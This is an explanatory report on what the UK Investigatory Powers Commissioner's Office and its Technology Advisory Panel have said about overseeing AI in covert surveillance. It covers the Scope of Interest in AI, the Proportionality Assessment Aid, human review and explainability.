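# What the UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office has said about AI and machine learning in surveillance

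## What IPCO is and how it makes its views known

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) authorises and inspects the use of covert powers by UK public authorities. These powers include intercepting communications, hacking devices, running informants and watching people without their knowledge. The authorities that hold them include the intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ), police forces, prisons and local councils. IPCO began work in 2017 under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs interception, hacking and the collection of communications data. Parliament amended the Act in 2024. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads IPCO. Sir Brian Leveson has held the post since October 2019 and began a third three-year term on 20 October 2025, according to the government's notice, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner Reappointment*.

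In IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), Leveson listed public authorities' growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the new challenges his office faces. IPCO and its advisers have also published separate documents on AI since 2025. How much weight a statement carries depends on who made it and which part of IPCO's work it concerns.

### Approval, inspection and errors

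Most of the more intrusive powers require a warrant approved in two stages, known as the double lock. A minister, or for some police powers a senior officer, must first decide that the intrusion on privacy is necessary and proportionate (no greater than its purpose justifies). A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews that decision on the principles a court would apply in judicial review. The warrant cannot take effect without the judge's approval, except in urgent cases, when the minister may issue it first and the judge then has three working days to confirm or refuse it.

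Communications data is the record of who contacted whom, when, from where and by what means, without the content of the message. Authorising Individuals, who are IPCO staff and not judges, decide most requests for it from police forces and other bodies. IPCO took on this work when it merged with the Office for Communications Data Authorisations on 1 March 2024. The requesting bodies decide the most urgent requests themselves. IPCO aims to answer the next most urgent within six hours and the least urgent by the end of the sixth working day.

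IPCO oversees about 600 authorities, and in 2024 it authorised over 300,000 applications and warrants. Nearly all of these were for communications data, so a judge sees only a small part of what IPCO authorises. IPCO's monthly figures for the communications data requests it handled through its main case system add up to roughly 298,000. In 2025 it made 346,998 communications data authorisations, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). IPCO also counts by application, and by that measure it authorised 316,961.

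IPCO's inspectors check afterwards how public authorities have used their powers. They carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 157 of police and other law enforcement bodies, 84 of local authorities, 53 of prisons and 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Each team visit counts as one inspection, so an agency that uses many powers is counted several times. Inspectors depend on access to documents, and in July 2024 the then Foreign Secretary refused them some that had been cited in applications for overseas operations. This was the first refusal by any public authority. Leveson disputed it, formally requested the documents under his power to compel disclosure, and received them from the next Foreign Secretary in September.

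Authorities report most of their errors to IPCO, which investigates these and any its inspectors find. Under the law, an error is serious only if it has caused someone significant prejudice or harm. The Commissioner must tell that person about a serious error if doing so is in the public interest. IPCO found no serious errors in 2024. It recorded four for 2025, as EconoTimes reported.

The Home Secretary allocated IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, while applications for communications data rose by 31.5% between 2020 and the end of 2024. In October 2024 the number of Judicial Commissioners fell from 15 to 13, and the days each works per year fell from 90 to 80, which reduced their total time from 1,350 days a year to 1,040. IPCO expects no loss of service on authorisations from this change, but it has warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent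 or less thorough. This matters particularly for AI because much of the processing by software happens after a warrant is in place, when inspection is the main check.

### The bulk powers

Bulk powers allow the intelligence agencies to collect or keep data in large quantities, most of it about people who are not under investigation. There are four of them:

- Bulk interception is the collection of communications in transit, chiefly those that people outside the British Islands send or receive.
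- Bulk equipment interference is hacking on a large scale, again with an overseas focus.
- Bulk acquisition obliges telecommunications operators to hand over communications data in quantity.
- Bulk personal datasets are sets of personal data, such as travel records, that an agency holds although most of the people in them are of no intelligence interest.

The 2024 amendments created a lighter regime for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. They also extended the double lock to the agencies' access to datasets that other organisations hold.

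Suppose a woman in Leeds emails her cousin in Lahore, and the message crosses a cable from which GCHQ collects under a bulk interception warrant. A minister and a Judicial Commissioner have approved the warrant. Software discards most of the traffic, such as film streams, almost immediately. It tests the rest against selectors, which are identifiers such as phone numbers or account names, or against more complex queries that combine several features. If the cousin's address is a selector, the system keeps the email and puts it on a list for an analyst. If nothing in the email matches, the system eventually deletes it without anyone seeing it.

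The analyst may read the email only if doing so is necessary and proportionate, and only for a reason that falls within one of the operational purposes in the warrant. Choosing material from the bulk collection to look at is called selection for examination. To read the messages of the woman in Leeds, GCHQ would need a targeted examination warrant, with its own double lock, because she is in the British Islands. A Judicial Commissioner must also approve in advance any selection that aims to identify confidential journalistic material or a journalist's source.

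Outside those exceptions, no judge reviews the individual choice. The warrant covers the collection and its purposes. What the software keeps, discards and shows an analyst depends on decisions that agency staff make later, and IPCO learns of these largely through inspection. Analysts also don't always start from a known selector. Martin (2026) explains in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that in target discovery the agency looks for previously unknown people who may be of intelligence interest, typically by using communications data. In such cases, the analysis itself brings a person to the agency's attention.

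It is unclear how tightly the operational purposes limit any of this. IPCO found that the agencies rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and it has been discussing with the government whether the list for bulk interception could be more specific. No agency has applied to modify a purpose. IPCO thinks this may mean that some of the descriptions are too general, but it also accepts that the agencies may need the breadth to respond quickly to a crisis.

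The reasons that staff record give auditors something firmer to check. MI5 reported 113 errors with bulk personal datasets in 2024, up from 43 in 2023, after strengthening its audit of the justifications staff enter when they examine a dataset. Most were typing mistakes in the details of a person or an identifier. The rise more likely reflects closer checking than worse conduct.

### Which statements carry most authority

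Very little of IPCO's work happens in public. Since the 2024 amendments, IPCO has been on the list of security bodies in the Freedom of Information Act, which gives material from or about it an absolute exemption from disclosure. Leveson has said he still intends to be as open as security permits. But outsiders who want to know what IPCO thinks about AI depend mostly on what it chooses to publish, and some of its publications carry more authority than others.

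The annual report has the highest standing of IPCO's publications. The Commissioner has a statutory duty to report to the Prime Minister each year, and the Prime Minister lays the report in Parliament, as IPCO's *Annual Reports* page sets out. Leveson, as Commissioner, sent the report for 2024 to the Prime Minister on 24 July 2025, and Starmer (2025) laid it on 16 December. Before laying a report, the Prime Minister consults IPCO and decides whether to withhold anything whose publication would damage, for example, national security or the fight against serious crime. In earlier years Leveson also wrote to the Prime Minister separately about details too sensitive to publish. He did not do so for 2024 because, after checks for accuracy and sensitivity, he was able to cover all matters in the report itself. A topic's absence from the 2024 report is therefore less likely to mean that a finding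 was kept secret than its absence from an earlier report.

Delay is the main weakness of these reports. IPCO has published its reports between ten and seventeen months after the end of the year they cover, and the one for 2025 came out on 29 October 2026. AI changes so fast that the inspectors' findings are one or two generations of software out of date by the time they are published.

Ministers and Parliament also decide whether to keep a rule that the Commissioner finds agencies have broken, because a finding in the annual report is not law. In the 2024 report, Leveson concluded that MI5 and GCHQ had committed an error when asking companies to disclose communications data voluntarily, because they had not had regard to a paragraph in the official code of practice. He also accepted that following the paragraph strictly would be unworkable. The government then left it out of the new code,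 which came into force on 6 June 2025.

IPCO also issues documents in its own name, which rank below the annual report. They include advisory notices, the guidance on its *Correspondence* page, and the Scope of Interest in AI, its March 2025 statement of which AI systems and uses fall within its oversight. Neither the Prime Minister nor Parliament has a formal part in them. These documents matter because IPCO also approves warrants, carries out inspections and can enforce its views. When MI5 disagreed with IPCO about how to weigh the proportionality of requests to American companies for stored messages, IPCO used its statutory power to demand information without waiting for MI5 to agree. It required MI5 and every other authority to state the period that any such request covered, so that a Judicial Commissioner could take it into account.

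Speeches and interviews rank lower. They are good evidence of what the Commissioner thinks, but they place no duty on an authority and do not settle how a Judicial Commissioner will decide an application. Leveson spoke at a conference on communications data in Liverpool in 2024 and to counter-terrorism officers in London, and he has given interviews, including the International Bar Association's *Interview with Sir Brian Leveson, UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner*.

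The Technology Advisory Panel is a group of outside experts, and its advice is not IPCO policy. The two are easy to confuse because IPCO publishes both. In its spring newsletter, IPCO (2025) announced two documents on AI in a single item: its own Scope of Interest and the panel's AI Proportionality Assessment Aid, a list of questions for judging whether an AI model is proportionate. The panel's annual report also appears as a chapter in the Commissioner's. This ranking excludes journalists, campaign groups and independent reviewers because they do not speak for IPCO, though they may well be right about it.

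### The Technology Advisory Panel and the Anderson reviews

The idea for the panel came from a 2016 review by David Anderson, a barrister who had already written one of the expert reports behind the bill that became the Act. While Parliament was considering the bill, the government asked him to assess the operational case for the bulk powers. He concluded that the powers were useful, or potentially useful in the case of bulk hacking, but he did not expect that judgement to hold forever. Wider encryption might make bulk interception less productive, new hacking techniques might damage devices unintentionally, and new methods of exploiting bulk data might create new threats to the privacy of the people in it. Whoever approved and monitored the powers would have to understand such changes as they came, so Anderson proposed a panel to advise on the impact of changing technology and on techniques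 for using the powers with less interference in people's privacy.

Parliament adopted the idea of a technology advisory panel. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page, the panel advises the Commissioner and the Judicial Commissioners, and may advise ministers if they ask. It makes no decisions, and its advice cannot bind the Judicial Commissioners. The chair is Muffy Calder, a computing scientist at the University of Glasgow. The other members are a probability theorist, a professor of computing and two engineers with long careers in and around government security work. The panel gives the judges access to technical knowledge they could hardly acquire alone.

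The government went back to Anderson in 2023 for advice on amending the Act. One of the two people who assisted him, John Davies, was a member of the panel, so the review and the panel are not fully independent of each other. In the *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Anderson (2023) called the improvement in practical applications of AI and machine learning perhaps the most striking development since 2016. He endorsed most of the limited changes that the government wanted. These included the lighter regime for low-privacy datasets, which he supported on condition that a Judicial Commissioner approve what went into it. He also thought that changes in the threat and in technology, including AI, would probably require replacing the whole Act for the 2030s. He submitted the review in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and developments in AI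 since then have not made that forecast look premature.

Anderson saw machine learning as a way for the agencies to cope with the growing volume and variety of data, provided that those who authorise and inspect their work kept up with the innovators, if necessary by using AI themselves. IPCO agrees that the Act needs longer-term reform and has described the present law as a complex patchwork that is hard to apply to real operations and hard to oversee. The 2024 amendments did not attempt that reform, so IPCO still has to judge the agencies' use of AI under a framework that Parliament designed in 2016.

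## Which uses of AI IPCO says it oversees

IPCO drafted its Scope of Interest in AI during 2024 with help from the Technology Advisory Panel, and published it on 26 March 2025. The Scope does not add to IPCO's legal powers, but inspectors use it as a basis for asking authorities what AI they have and how they use it.

### The definition

In its 2024 annual report, IPCO explains what counts as AI and which uses of it fall within its remit. A system counts as AI if it operates autonomously, can adapt to new information, or generates new outputs such as text, images or predictions. One of these features appears to be enough, since IPCO joins them with "or", and there may be others it doesn't list, since it introduces them with "include".

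The word "predictions" makes the definition broad enough to cover chatbots and image generators, but also much older statistical software, such as a program that scores how likely two phone numbers are to belong to the same person. The Scope covers systems regardless of who built them, including bespoke tools, off-the-shelf products, and AI features inside commonly used software. An officer may therefore be using AI in IPCO's sense without having chosen to, for example because a supplier's update added a summarising button to the email program.

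IPCO lists four kinds of AI use, all of which depend on an investigatory power. AI may support an application for a power, help to carry out the authorised activity, analyse the data obtained, or manage the retention, sharing or deletion of that data. In its spring newsletter, IPCO (2025) likewise limited its interest to AI that public authorities use in the context of those powers. Software that plans a police force's shifts is outside this scope, however advanced it is.

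### More people, and a different intrusion

IPCO (2025) gave two main concerns on the web page that announced the Scope. AI may allow authorities to investigate more people, and it may change the intrusion on privacy, whether intended or collateral. Collateral intrusion affects people who are not the subject of the investigation.

The number of people under surveillance matters because staff time has always limited it. Somebody had to listen to the calls and read the messages, so an authority had to choose whom to investigate. Software that does the same work in minutes removes much of that limit, even if the law doesn't change. The double lock is not well suited to catching an increase, because the minister and the judge look at one application at a time, and each application may be proportionate on its own. Published totals would not reliably show an increase either, because they count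 warrants and authorisations rather than people, and a single bulk warrant can affect a great many people. By IPCO's count, the total across all powers rose from 271,692 in 2020 to 363,656 in 2024.

AI could increase or reduce intrusion. Suppose the police hack a suspect's phone under a warrant and copy 40,000 messages. Officers working by hand might read the few hundred he sent around the date of the crime. A language model can go through all of them and write an account of his debts, health and friendships, which deepens the intended intrusion. If the account also covers his sister's illness, that is collateral intrusion. But the same model could pick out the thirty messages about the crime, and then no officer would read his sister's messages.

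In March 2025, IPCO used the word "change", which allows for both outcomes. In the annual report, it put more weight on the harm, saying it was particularly focused on how AI may increase the scale, speed or depth of intrusion. The panel's AI Proportionality Assessment Aid, which IPCO publishes separately, covers how to weigh such effects.

### Six cases

The annual report's wording is general, so the examples below apply it to particular systems. The verdicts are interpretations, not IPCO rulings.

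A detective might ask the chatbot in her force's office software to draft a request for a suspect's call records. The chatbot generates text and supports an application, so it is within the Scope. It does not process the call records, but faster drafting could lead to more requests, and a fluent justification may hide that nobody thought hard about whether the request was necessary. In 2024 IPCO refined its system for recording why it returns applications to the people who made them. Those records of returned applications could eventually show whether machine-drafted requests have distinctive faults, provided authorities disclose which requests were machine-drafted.

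**Machine translation of intercepted calls** is also within the Scope, because the software generates new text and analyses data obtained through an investigatory power. An agency with few speakers of a language could examine calls it would otherwise not have listened to, and a mistranslated idiom might cast suspicion on an innocent person. Using the same software to translate a foreign newspaper would be outside the Scope, because an analyst can buy a newspaper without using an investigatory power.

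A **hand-written keyword filter** keeps any message that contains a word from a list typed by an analyst. It does not adapt or generate anything new. The more sensible reading of "autonomously" excludes it, because if running unattended were enough, nearly every program would be AI. If the software began to add words to the list based on earlier results, it would be adapting and would come within the Scope.

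IPCO can inspect the filter as part of the interception whether or not it meets the definition of AI. The definition only determines whether inspectors treat it as AI. Even if they don't, it might be useful to ask some of the questions they would ask about AI, since a crude filter on a bulk collection can affect far more people than a good translation program.

The Scope covers a model that recommends which intercepted files to delete, because the model predicts which files staff will still need and helps to manage deletion. This holds even if a person approves every recommendation, since the Scope doesn't require a system to be autonomous. Such a model might reduce intrusion by clearing out data that staff would have left for years. It might also prolong the intrusion if its developers tuned it so cautiously that it marks nearly everything as useful.

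**Analysis of public posts without authorisation.** Council officers might use AI to summarise a man's public posts. If they need no authorisation to read the posts, they are not using an investigatory power, so the analysis is outside the Scope.

An authority may still need an authorisation, however. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, covert surveillance generally requires authorisation if an authority carries it out for a specific investigation and is likely to obtain private information about someone. Glancing at one post would not normally meet that test, but using software to assemble five years of posts into an account of the man's movements and friendships may well do so. An authority that fails to notice that its use of AI can create a need for authorisation will have no application to show IPCO. The position is clearer for an intelligence agency that keeps such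 posts as a bulk personal dataset, because it needs authorisation to keep them and its analysis of them is within the Scope.

**Overt live facial recognition.** IPCO's *What we do* page describes its remit as covert powers. This excludes cameras that police set up in a shopping street, with signs, to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The system is AI, because each match is a kind of prediction, and it scans large numbers of people who are not suspected of anything. So the boundary depends on the legal power in use, not on how intrusive the system is. If police hid cameras to find a particular suspect, they would ordinarily need an authorisation, and the same software would then come within the Scope.

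### Leveson's remarks on AI

Leveson's remarks have been broader and less exact than the Scope. Early in 2025 he chaired a discussion of public attitudes to data processing for national security at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. According to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, he said there that AI "could soon underpin the investigatory cycle" and could let investigations cover far more people than was previously possible. The discussion was about a CETaS study that drew on a poll of 3,554 adults and a citizens' panel of 33. More people supported than opposed the agencies' processing of personal data, but only one in ten supported the use of predictive tools.

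King's College London's *Overseeing the use of covert powers by the state* (2025) records that Leveson spoke to students on 27 March 2025, the day after IPCO published the Scope, about how new technologies may challenge his work. IPCO's language was firmer by July, when he sent the 2024 annual report to the Prime Minister. The report described AI as increasingly embedded in national security and law enforcement operations, and listed oversight of AI among its eight principal issues. But its chapter on technology mostly describes how IPCO intends to find out about authorities' use of AI. The chapter names no AI system that any authority uses and gives no findings about one.

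In IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report* (2025), a statement released with the report that December, Leveson said that IPCO's work was growing more complex and demanded greater technical expertise as it broadened its oversight of AI. He also called the growing volume of applications and constrained resources a persistent concern. He did not say that IPCO lacked the expertise it needed, but the Technology Advisory Panel, its most obvious source of that expertise, had only six members in 2024, and they also had to follow other technologies, such as the next generations of mobile networks.

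Leveson again raised his concerns about advancing technology in a July 2026 interview with the International Bar Association. He became Lord Leveson of Liverpool the following month (IPCO, *Lord Leveson*, 2026), so recent documents may use either name.

### IPCO's own use of AI

IPCO has also considered using AI in its own work, as Anderson suggested in 2023 that overseers might have to. In late 2024 it began what it calls early exploration. Staff studied the government's guidance on adopting AI, compared it with the inefficiencies in IPCO's own systems, and identified a few possible uses, which the annual report does not specify. IPCO says it will keep "a human in the loop" and will not outsource its decisions to AI tools.

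That commitment is clear about who decides, but it leaves more room for AI in the work that comes before a decision. If software condensed a long warrant application into a page for a Judicial Commissioner, the Commissioner would still decide, but might not see a weakness that the summary left out. IPCO's wording does not rule this out, though nothing suggests that IPCO plans it. The Scope would not apply, because it concerns the authorities that IPCO oversees, not IPCO itself.

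IPCO promised that its annual report for 2025 would include updates on its oversight of AI and its own use of AI. Press accounts of that report covered other subjects. Martin wrote about storage devices that GCHQ could not account for and an unreliable method of target discovery, which he does not describe as AI. EconoTimes wrote about the numbers of authorisations and errors. This coverage does not show that IPCO left out the updates.

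### Privacy International's case that the law has gaps

On 3 November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International released *Artifical Intelligence Agencies* (the spelling is the group's own), a report on how the UK's intelligence agencies use AI and what regulates them. The group argues that the Investigatory Powers Act does not meet the demands of AI and leaves serious gaps that can undermine people's rights. It also points out that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law that might otherwise fill those gaps. It wants stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making.

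The group acknowledges that its account of what the agencies do with AI is partly guesswork. It had limited public information and made assumptions based on other countries' practice and on what AI tools can do. Some of the account is well supported. A companion article, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, reports that in 2024 the then heads of the CIA and MI6 said publicly that they were using AI to summarise material and to find key information in large amounts of data. The evidence is thinner for other uses on the group's list, such as analysing sentiment and predicting people's movements. The article also cites an extra £330 million over four years for the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests in technology start-ups. This funding is good evidence of the government's ambitions, but it does not show that an agency has used a particular tool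 on anyone's data.

The companion article's conclusion that the agencies are using AI "with few guardrails or consequences" seems too strong. An agency that runs AI over intercepted messages still needs a double-lock warrant for the interception, and IPCO's inspectors can ask about the software. But the legal argument can still be made without the guesswork. The Act regulates how agencies obtain and examine data but sets no specific standard of accuracy or fairness for the AI they use to do so. IPCO has addressed some of this in a document that it wrote itself and could withdraw.

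Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view of AI law in general two months earlier. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI. The committee examined businesses and public authorities of all kinds, and it credited the government with important steps to reduce some risks, especially around national security. Its findings therefore only indirectly support a claim about the intelligence agencies.

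IPCO is more confident about the present arrangements. Leveson said in December 2025 that IPCO provides rigorous, independent scrutiny, and he wrote in the annual report that he hears oversight bodies abroad hold up the UK system as a benchmark. IPCO says it is working with authorities to keep their use of AI lawful, necessary and proportionate. These statements came before Privacy International's report. They also concern the quality of oversight, whereas the group's main complaint is about the law, which IPCO has itself asked to see reformed in the longer term.

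The security minister, Dan Jarvis, spoke at an IPCO event in London on 10 November 2026, a week after Privacy International published its report. He defended the powers as supporting public safety, but said that the legal framework needs continued review as AI and other technologies change, and that privacy and democratic freedoms require safeguards. He was speaking for the government, not for IPCO, and EconoTimes reported no proposal from him for new rules on AI. Privacy International wants Parliament to forbid certain uses in all circumstances, whereas the Scope, as IPCO describes it, forbids none and subjects each use to the ordinary tests of necessity and proportionality.

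## Proportionality, human review and explainability

IPCO's Scope of Interest in AI identifies the uses of AI that inspectors will ask about, but gives no method for weighing them. The Technology Advisory Panel's main response to that problem is the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a list of questions for each stage of a model's life. The panel settled on questions after several years of looking for something closer to a measurement.

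### From measurement to questions

Muffy Calder, the panel's chair, at first thought that proportionality could largely be assessed mathematically. In Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, her first public interview as chair, she recalled wondering how to compare data about a few people over a long period with data about a few people over a short one. The panel held a conference on privacy metrics in 2018, and in October 2021 it produced a paper on metrics that could help in judging proportionality. IPCO (2021) described the paper as partly a specification for a programme of research, so the panel did not yet have a usable measure.

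The Technology Advisory Panel's *Proportionality aide memoire* (November 2022) lists the factors that a decision-maker should consider and stars those that usually carry more weight. The starred factors include urgency, the amount and sensitivity of the data, and whether people or machines will inspect it. The use of data to train machine-learning tools also comes under a starred heading, so the panel already treated training as part of the assessment.

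A longer companion paper, the Technology Advisory Panel's *Proportionality Guidelines* (2022), includes sketches of how one factor might vary with another. In one, analysts compare sets of phone numbers to find recurring numbers. Each new set helps at first, but later sets add mostly irrelevant numbers and the analysts learn less. The panel called these sketches contrived, said that "guidelines are guidelines not tramlines", and left the balancing to judgement.

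*Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), published through CETaS, developed the factors into a framework for automated analysis. The framework groups its questions under datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. Calder chairs the panel and the framework drew on the panel's papers, so it is not an independent check on the panel's thinking. The evidence was also thin. The team spoke to 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement, and acknowledged that it had heard little from academics or people without operational experience.

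Some of those 14, especially the lawyers, worried that numbers would give false confidence in cases that depend on detail. By 2025 Calder had come to a similar view. She told Computer Weekly that she doubted there would ever be "metrics of intrusion in a quantified sense", because too much depends on context. The Aid, which the panel published on 17 April 2025, therefore has no scores or thresholds. It builds on the CETaS framework but arranges the questions by stage, so that the people who commission, build, test or use a model can find the ones relevant to them.

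### The right tool and the legal test

The panel states that the Aid is not the legal test of proportionality under the Investigatory Powers Act. Its purpose is to establish whether an AI model is the appropriate tool for a task. The legal test comes from a 2013 Supreme Court case, *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*, and Janjeva and colleagues set out its four questions:

- Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
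- Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
- Could a less intrusive measure achieve the same objective?
- Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

The Aid can supply facts for the last three. If a model's errors far outnumber its correct results, its connection to the objective is weak. But a tool's quality does not by itself determine whether using it is lawful. A council might have a well-tested, unbiased model for identifying people who drop litter, and a court could still find the aim too trivial to justify reading their messages. Police looking for a kidnapped child might lawfully use a mediocre model if they have nothing better and no time to build it.

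The panel and the courts also differ over how much the number of people affected matters. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition in South Wales, the Court of Appeal held that a negligible impact on one man did not carry more weight because the cameras had also scanned other people. "It is not a question of simple multiplication," the judges wrote. The panel's 2022 papers, by contrast, list as a factor how intrusion scales from individuals to populations, and the Aid's questions cover the effect on whole communities. The conflict is limited because the claimant, Bridges, had complained only about the impact on himself. Parliament plainly thought that numbers mattered when it gave bulk personal datasets their own safeguards.

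### The four stages

At the concept stage, before anyone builds a model, the Technology Advisory Panel asks why AI would suit the task better than any other automated method, why the past is a good predictor of future behaviour in this case, and why fixed rules wouldn't work. These questions could end a project at this stage, for example if an agency already knows which twenty phone numbers it wants and can use a list.

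The panel also asks about the consequences if the model wrongly flags a record (a false positive) or wrongly passes one over (a false negative), in both urgent and non-urgent cases. It asks which biases the designers cannot avoid, how often staff will retrain the model, and who may change its settings.

Training a model on a great deal of personal data is intrusive, but it might reduce intrusion in operation by allowing an agency to collect less, and more relevant, data. Janjeva and colleagues took this possibility seriously, but they wanted agencies to measure whether the reduction happened. Without that check, agencies could use the promise of future privacy to justify almost any amount of training data.

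Most of the questions about training and testing concern data. Developers should consider whether they could use less of it, what sensitive facts someone could infer from it, and whether the labels reveal more than the task requires. They should also check that the training, test and live data match. A speech model trained on clear recordings of southern English voices will probably make more mistakes on a noisy call between two Glaswegians, which may lead an analyst to open the wrong person's messages.

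An agency that buys a ready-made model from an outside supplier also needs assurance about where the training data came from and whether fine-tuning the model in-house could leak data to the supplier. The panel expects this information to be available from the warrant paperwork and the model card, a document in which developers describe a model and its tests. A Judicial Commissioner can question the information if it is in the warrant paperwork.

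A sound model can still be wrong for a particular job, so at the operation stage the panel asks whether each use is appropriate given the urgency, the likely errors and the quality of the live data. It also asks whether the system can deliver results in stages, which would let staff stop once they have what they need, before the model produces results about more people.

The last stage, exploitation of results, covers what happens to a result after the model produces it. The panel asks who can see the result, whether they have been trained to understand the model's limits, and how they would report harm resulting from a mistake. It also asks whether results pass directly into another model.

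### Human review as intrusion and as safeguard

When an analyst opens someone's messages to check whether a model was right to flag them, that person loses some privacy. If nobody checks, the person may be investigated because of a software error. The panel therefore asks both whether an authority could reduce human inspection and whether it should increase it. In its overall evaluation, the panel asks whether human inspection is "minimal and feasible".

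People disagree about whether software intrudes less than a person does. One government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that selection by machine does invade privacy, but that it matters that no person has yet seen the data. A police lawyer said that a computer should not do what a human would not be allowed to do, and thought that machine processing that met this rule might "perhaps" be less intrusive. In *Bridges*, the court treated the intrusion from scanning an unmatched face as negligible, but not zero. Computer Weekly reported that Marion Oswald, who co-wrote the framework, has since argued that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if no one ever sees it.

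*UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), the CETaS study whose launch discussion Leveson chaired, reports a survey of public opinion supplemented by a small citizens' panel. The polling company, Savanta, described the survey's design in *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025). Savanta interviewed 3,035 UK adults online between 31 October and 25 November 2024 and weighted the results to represent the adult population. It also interviewed 519 people aged 18 to 24, whom it weighted separately.

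Neither the survey nor the citizens' panel gave any sign that people consider automated processing inherently more or less intrusive, or more or less fair, than human processing. Respondents cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy. The panel supported machine learning provided there were safeguards, human oversight and assurances of accuracy and fairness. An agency therefore can't assume that the public will accept more collection just because only software reads most of the data.

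Support depended heavily on the purpose. According to Biometric Update's *8 in 10 Brits support biometrics, personal data collection for national security*, 79% supported the agencies' processing of personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime, but only 52% supported it to shape long-term strategy. 42% supported creating tools to predict behaviour, and 28% opposed it. The 42% is safer to rely on than the one in ten that Computer Weekly reported from the launch, because it also appears in Northumbria University's *Study identifies attitudes towards personal data processing for national security*, a press release from Oswald's university.

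Many of these opinions may be loosely held. Only 7% of respondents felt they understood the agencies' work "a lot", while 61% answered "slightly" or "not at all". Carter reported in *79% Support Personal Data Being Processed to Investigate Crime* that just 15% were completely aware that the agencies can collect information about people in the UK without their knowledge. Leveson welcomed the research as a foundation for "balanced dialogue and informed decision-making", which is well short of adopting its findings as IPCO policy.

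### Ten million records

Even a low error rate can leave human reviewers with many false matches to check. Suppose an agency holds 10 million records, each about a different person, and 100 of them matter to an investigation. A model finds 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000 records. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 10,090 flagged records would be relevant. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours, roughly a working year for one analyst.

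At the concept stage, the agency would have to explain what it was comparing the model with. Without the model, analysts might have searched for a few known phone numbers and opened 300 records. Compared with that, the model exposes nearly 10,000 more people to human review, and the agency would need to show that the extra correct hits justified this. Compared with reading all 10 million records by hand, the model spares 99.9% of people from human review, but nobody would have read them all, since that would take nearly 1.7 million hours.

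The development questions concern how far to trust the 90%. If the developers had only 20 known cases to test on and the model found 18 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Error rates may also differ between communities, which an average would not show. If one community accounts for a tenth of the records but half of the false flags, its members are wrongly flagged at nine times the rate of everyone else.

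In an operation, the answer depends on urgency. If the agency feared an attack within a day, it would need 70 people working round the clock to finish the review in time. It could start with the records the model scored highest and stop when reviewers no longer found relevant ones, which is the kind of staged delivery the panel asks about. It could also raise the threshold for a flag. If that cut the false flags to 1,000 and the correct hits to 70, the review would take about 180 hours, but the agency would miss 30 relevant records instead of ten.

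The Aid contains no rule for choosing between these settings. Janjeva and colleagues cite earlier CETaS research in which intelligence analysts generally considered a missed threat the most serious kind of error and were likely to tolerate more false positives under pressure. They add that false positives can harm the people wrongly flagged and draw investigators away from the real culprits.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the analysts correctly confirmed all 90 hits but wrongly confirmed just 1% of the false flags, about 100 innocent people would go forward to the next step of the investigation, more than the number of correct hits. The agency would therefore need a way to trace and correct such mistakes at the exploitation stage. This is a practical concern because GCHQ has misidentified innocent people in its own work.

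The panel anticipated the problem of volume in its 2022 guidelines. In one example, the number of movement-detection results that need a human check grows exponentially with the algorithm's uncertainty, until human inspection "becomes intractable". An authority that promises human review without estimating how many hours it will take may be unable to provide it.

### Results that people can understand and defend

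Explainability usually means how far people can understand why a model produced a result. The 2023 framework used the word, but the Aid does not. The Technology Advisory Panel instead asks how far results are "understandable and actionable", whether the training process is transparent, and whether the processes around the model would "hold up to evidential scrutiny". A model could do well on one of these and badly on another.

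An analyst reviewing one of the 10,090 flagged records might see only a score of 0.93. She may then have to read a good deal of the person's data to find out whether the flag is right. If the system instead shows that the person's phone contacted three numbers already under investigation, she can check those contacts and perhaps close the record in two minutes. The second result is understandable without knowing the mathematics inside the model, and actionable because she knows what to check. Checking it also intrudes less on the person's privacy, so clear results can ease the conflict between protecting privacy and catching errors.

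Process transparency matters more to the people who build and test the model than to the analyst. The panel asks about manual interventions and randomness in training. Two models trained on identical data can differ if training includes random steps, and a developer who adjusts a model by hand may not record why. An inspector would need records of the random steps and the manual changes to establish why last year's version flagged someone whom this year's does not.

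Evidential scrutiny is the most demanding of the three, because it assumes that someone will challenge the evidence. A defence lawyer might ask which version of the model the police used, what data it analysed, who set the threshold and whether anything had corrupted the files. UK law generally keeps intercepted material out of criminal trials, so scrutiny of that material is more likely to come from IPCO's inspectors or from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance. In either case, the agency would need to have kept records, even if the analyst's screen had shown a clear explanation.

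Calder's remarks to Computer Weekly help explain this preference for specific questions. She said people "very rightly" raise fairness, transparency and bias, but don't always work out what those words mean in a technical setting. When the interviewer asked how the bodies IPCO oversees are using AI, she said the question was best put to those bodies.

### When one model feeds another

The panel gives particular attention to model chains, in which one model's results pass into another system without human intervention. The results might be used to train a second model or retrain the first, or another model might analyse them. They might also be added to a dataset from which the first model later collects data.

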